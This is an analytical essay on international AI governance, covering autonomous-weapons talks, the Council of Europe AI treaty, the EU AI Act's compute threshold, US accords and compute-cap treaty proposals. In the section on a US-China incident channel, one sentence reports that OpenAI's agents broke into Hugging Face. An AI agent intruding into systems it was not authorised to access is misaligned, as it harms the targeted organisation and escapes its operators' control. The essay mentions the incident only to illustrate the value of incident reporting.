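Both sides also appeal to unpredictability, but they mean different things by it. The Red Cross means that a commander cannot foresee what a particular weapon will do, whereas a bullet follows a predictable path. The United States means that nobody can foresee how the technology will develop. Both claims can be true, so the Red Cross can use unpredictability to argue for a ban while the United States uses it to argue for delay.

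A commander who sends a drone to attack tanks in an empty desert for 20 minutes has a fairly good idea of what it might hit. She does not have one if the same drone searches a city for a week and adjusts its own instructions along the way. A rule against weapons whose effects nobody can foresee would forbid the second use without requiring anyone to predict what drones will be like in 2035. The American worry that rules will become obsolete is therefore a good objection to detailed technical standards, but not to a principle of this kind. France's 1907 rule on undefended towns survived the arrival of aeroplanes for the same reason.

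The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, would ban the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited". To make effects easier to foresee, it suggested limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It also suggested that a system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning as it operates.

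States then weakened the text. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records complaints in January 2026 that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability was already missing. In an August working paper, the Red Cross defended the draft's prohibitions and opposed any narrowing of its definition of an autonomous weapon (ICRC, 2026). Brazil said in September that the final version no longer recognised a prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

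Deleting disputed passages made consensus possible, but it also left more to discuss. The December draft had included a provision on the review of modified weapons. France listed this subject among the missing elements, and the United States gave it as a reason for more meetings. Whatever the delegates intended, a state that wants delay can get it by objecting to a passage and then pointing out that the issue remains unsettled.

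A ban on unpredictable weapons would be hard to apply in practice because someone must decide how predictable a weapon has to be. If a weapon never hits a civilian object in 3,000 simulated attacks, testers can be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that its error rate is below about one in a thousand. That estimate holds only for conditions like those in the test, and an enemy can deliberately change them, for example by disguising army lorries as buses.

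### Binding rules that leave weapons out

Some governments have accepted binding rules on AI where weapons are not involved. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Countries outside Europe can join. The United States, Israel, Britain and the EU all signed on the first day.

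The treaty requires its parties to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. Parties must assess and reduce risks, make systems transparent enough to oversee, and give people a way to complain if a system violates their rights. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but the treaty itself bans none.

These duties are mostly procedural, which makes them easier to accept under uncertainty. A government can promise to assess risks without knowing what the assessment will find, but it would need to know much more, or be bolder, to promise not to build a certain system.

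The treaty has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Research is mostly exempt until a system is available for use. The duties apply fully to public authorities and companies acting for them, but each party chooses whether to apply them directly to other companies or use "other appropriate measures" for those companies. A state that signs is not bound until it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force, which takes five ratifications, at least three from members of the Council of Europe.

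The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires more. It bans some uses, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those that sort job applications, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. Unlike the weapons convention, it did not need every government's consent, because EU governments can pass such a law by a weighted majority.

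The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they match or exceed the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale. Nobody can measure this directly before a model exists. The law therefore presumes it if a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model. A common rule of thumb estimates the number:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

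A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training a model with 120 billion parameters on the same number of tokens would take 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the threshold, though the two models might be almost equally capable.

The training-compute threshold is a stand-in for an unknown capability, and the law allows for mistakes in both directions. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can classify a model below it as a systemic risk if the model seems dangerous. The Commission can also change the threshold, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, since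 a government that dislikes a new threshold is still bound by it. One advantage over a capability test is that a developer can calculate the figure before training begins. A known weakness is that the threshold ignores the computing power a model uses when it answers.

In 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, 16 and 12 months later than originally planned. The technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late, and the Commission also wanted to reduce the burden on business.

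Regulators delayed the rules for software that sorts job applications but kept the threshold for the most advanced models, which they understand much less. That choice is odd if uncertainty was the main reason for the delay. It is partly explained by late standards, and probably also because high-risk duties affect thousands of European employers and manufacturers, while most of the largest models come from American companies.

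### An American accord and a dialogue with China

The United States has preferred non-binding arrangements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. It could still make a difference if auditors publish their findings, since a company that breaks a public promise risks losing customers.

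Four days earlier, the United States had announced two arrangements with China after a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping. One is a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the other is a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Axios described them in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments used different names for the dialogue, which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

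An incident channel is useful even between rivals. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face in July, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the break-in before Beijing responded to it as an attack. The channel is easy to accept because neither side has to stop building anything or let inspectors in, but for the same reason it does little to slow an AI race.

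### Who refuses, and when

Four explanations for these choices compete. They overlap, but each predicts something different about who refuses binding rules and what would change their minds.

| Explanation | Who should refuse | When they should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the technology | Most states, since all know about equally little | Once the facts are clearer, or if the rule is temporary |
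| Military or commercial advantage | States that lead or expect to | When the rule exempts what they value, or they fall behind |
| Inability to verify | States that fear cheating, whether ahead or behind | Once inspection works |
| Domestic politics | States whose voters or companies object | After a change of government or of public mood |

Uncertainty about the technology is a poor explanation for which states refuse, and not a much better one for when. Austria and Russia face the same unpredictable technology and draw opposite conclusions from it. In September, the United States said that a shared definition of autonomous weapons had "long eluded us" and welcomed the one the group had just agreed on. Two months later it still wanted only optional guidelines. It is fair to reply that AI had changed so much since 2020 that uncertainty had not really fallen. But according to Le Poidevin,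 some European states have recently left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. Landmines are an old and well-understood weapon, so uncertainty about the technology cannot be the reason they left.

Uncertainty about AI explains the kind of agreements states have made better than it explains their refusals. States that don't know which systems are dangerous have agreed to assess risks, report incidents and keep talking, steps that are useful whichever systems turn out to be dangerous.

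A state's advantage in a technology is the best predictor of whether it refuses rules on that technology. The United States, Russia and Israel, which all have advanced arms industries, were reluctant to accept binding rules on autonomous weapons. None of the seven states that proposed negotiations is a leading military power in AI. The exemptions follow the same pattern. The United States could sign the Council of Europe's treaty in 2024 partly because the treaty did not apply to its armed forces and left it free to decide how to treat its companies.

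Several states have backed or been open to rules on autonomous weapons even though their military or industrial interests might suggest otherwise. Ukraine depends on drones to fight Russia, yet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists it among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. France and Germany, which both have large arms industries, and Finland, which has since left the landmine treaty, were among the 39 parties behind Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that these states and three observers declared themselves ready to move towards negotiations.

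Russia's expected veto may explain some of this support, because states risk little by supporting a proposal they expect to be blocked. Ukraine also needs the goodwill of European governments that want a treaty, and would benefit from limits on Russian drones if Russia ever obeyed them. France and Germany were less willing to accept binding rules when their own companies had something to lose. In November 2023, they and Italy opposed binding duties in the AI Act for developers of general-purpose models, when French and German start-ups were building such models. On weapons, France said in September 2026 that it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would also work with others on something weaker.

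It is hard to tell whether China fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, a leading AI power would resist new rules for emerging technologies, but China said that it favoured them. However, it asked only for a mandate acceptable to all, and a state that knows others will object can ask for that without risking new rules.

Countries that are behind in AI do not always want limits on it either. Dwan told Goldberg that during negotiations on a UN agreement on digital cooperation, some developing countries suspected that "safety" was a way to deny them AI, much as rules against the spread of nuclear weapons restrict access to nuclear technology. Rabitz expects states without a technology to fear it, which fits weapons, but many poor countries see civilian AI as a chance for faster economic growth. For them, a strict rule could preserve other countries' lead. Dwan thinks agreement on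 the need for safety rules has grown since those negotiations.

**Inability to verify** compliance is probably not the main worry of Russia, the United States and India, since they did not ask for inspections in September 2026. States also banned blinding lasers without inspections. Verification still ought to be a serious obstacle, because a drone that a pilot flies by radio may need only new software to choose its own targets, and an inspector might see no difference. The American concern in 2023 that a treaty would constrain only the countries that obeyed it was partly about this.

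Verification probably matters more for limits on the most advanced AI, where one secret project could decide a race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking such limits by tracking chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Inspectors would track chips from the factory and allow more than 16 top-end ones (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to operate together only in monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, so a workable inspection scheme may be necessary for such a treaty but not enough to produce one.

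Domestic politics explains changes of position better than it explains long-standing ones. The American position on autonomous weapons was much the same in 2020, 2023 and 2026, under Trump, Biden and Trump again, so it does not depend on who is president. The American position on civilian AI did change. The Biden government signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe's treaty, but in February 2025 the new Trump government refused to sign even a non-binding declaration at a summit in Paris. Britain also refused, though it had the same government that had signed the treaty five months earlier, so elections cannot fully explain the refusals. American law also makes binding promises harder to keep, because a formal treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

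On this record, advantage is the best single predictor of which states refuse limits on weapons, while commercial interest and elections matter more for civilian AI. Motives remain hard to prove because a state that wants to keep its lead has good reason to cite uncertainty instead. Offering a binding rule that expires could help distinguish the two motives. A government sincerely worried about obsolete rules should accept a five-year treaty much more readily than a permanent one, while a government that expects to lead for those five years will refuse both.

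### Agreements with a way out

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI: Objectives and Exit* (Finke, 2026) considers how such an offer might work for the most advanced AI. It starts from a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. NATO's members and China would sign, and some less advanced countries might stay out. Finke asks when the parties should raise the cap. None of the earlier treaties Finke examined, including those on nuclear arms, biological weapons and the ozone layer, named a condition for ending the whole agreement because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mainly dealt with how a dissatisfied state could leave.

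Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they would show that the danger had been dealt with, how easily others could check them, how much freedom they would leave states, and whether anything similar has worked before.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Freedom for states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state reports extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
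| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The easiest conditions to check are not the most accurate. A date is clear but does not measure danger, and companies could spend the waiting time preparing to race as soon as it arrived. Progress on safety is what matters, but experts do not agree on how to tell when there has been enough. The rating for incidents looks generous, because the cap would keep new systems relatively weak and a clean record would reveal little about the stronger ones that followed. Finke also notes that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents deliberately.

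Finke proposes imposing the cap first and settling the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions, and the parties would have to agree to them. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build one. The quickest such project so far took about four months, so the parties would have just enough time to leave and stay ahead. But a party could also exploit a short notice period by preparing buildings and chips while still a member, giving notice, and beginning training on the day it left, when its rivals had barely finished building. Finke cites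 a sample of treaties in which about seven in ten required longer notice. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause entirely if no outside country could realistically catch up.

Under Finke's plan, the cap disappears by default if the parties cannot agree. This favours whoever wants fewer limits, as the expiry of the 1899 balloon ban did, but a leading state may refuse to sign without it. Scher and colleagues instead want a halt for as long as safety requires, possibly decades. They would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU only adds duties, because they believe nobody knows where the danger begins and a cap set too high could be disastrous. The EU and Scher and colleagues respond to the same uncertainty with very different rules because they disagree about how bad a mistake would be.

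A fixed cap on computing power also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. If those improvements tripled what developers could get from the same computing power each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve after five years what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research too, but research limits are harder to define and far harder to check than a count of chips. Negotiators could instead lower the cap every year, but a state that already found the first cap hard to accept would be unlikely to agree to that in advance.

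A treaty could also take effect only when all the leading AI states have ratified it, so that none has to stop while a rival continues. But this would give each of those states a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries, and it has never entered into force.

Negotiators in the weapons talks could try a milder version before their new mandate ends in 2028. Switzerland has said it is open to an arrangement that combines binding and political elements. A short protocol with a review date could contain the few prohibitions that most armies already claim to observe. The technical measures could go into guidelines that states can revise as the weapons change. This arrangement would almost completely answer the American objection about obsolete rules. Russia, which says it sees no case for any new limits, would still have to agree.
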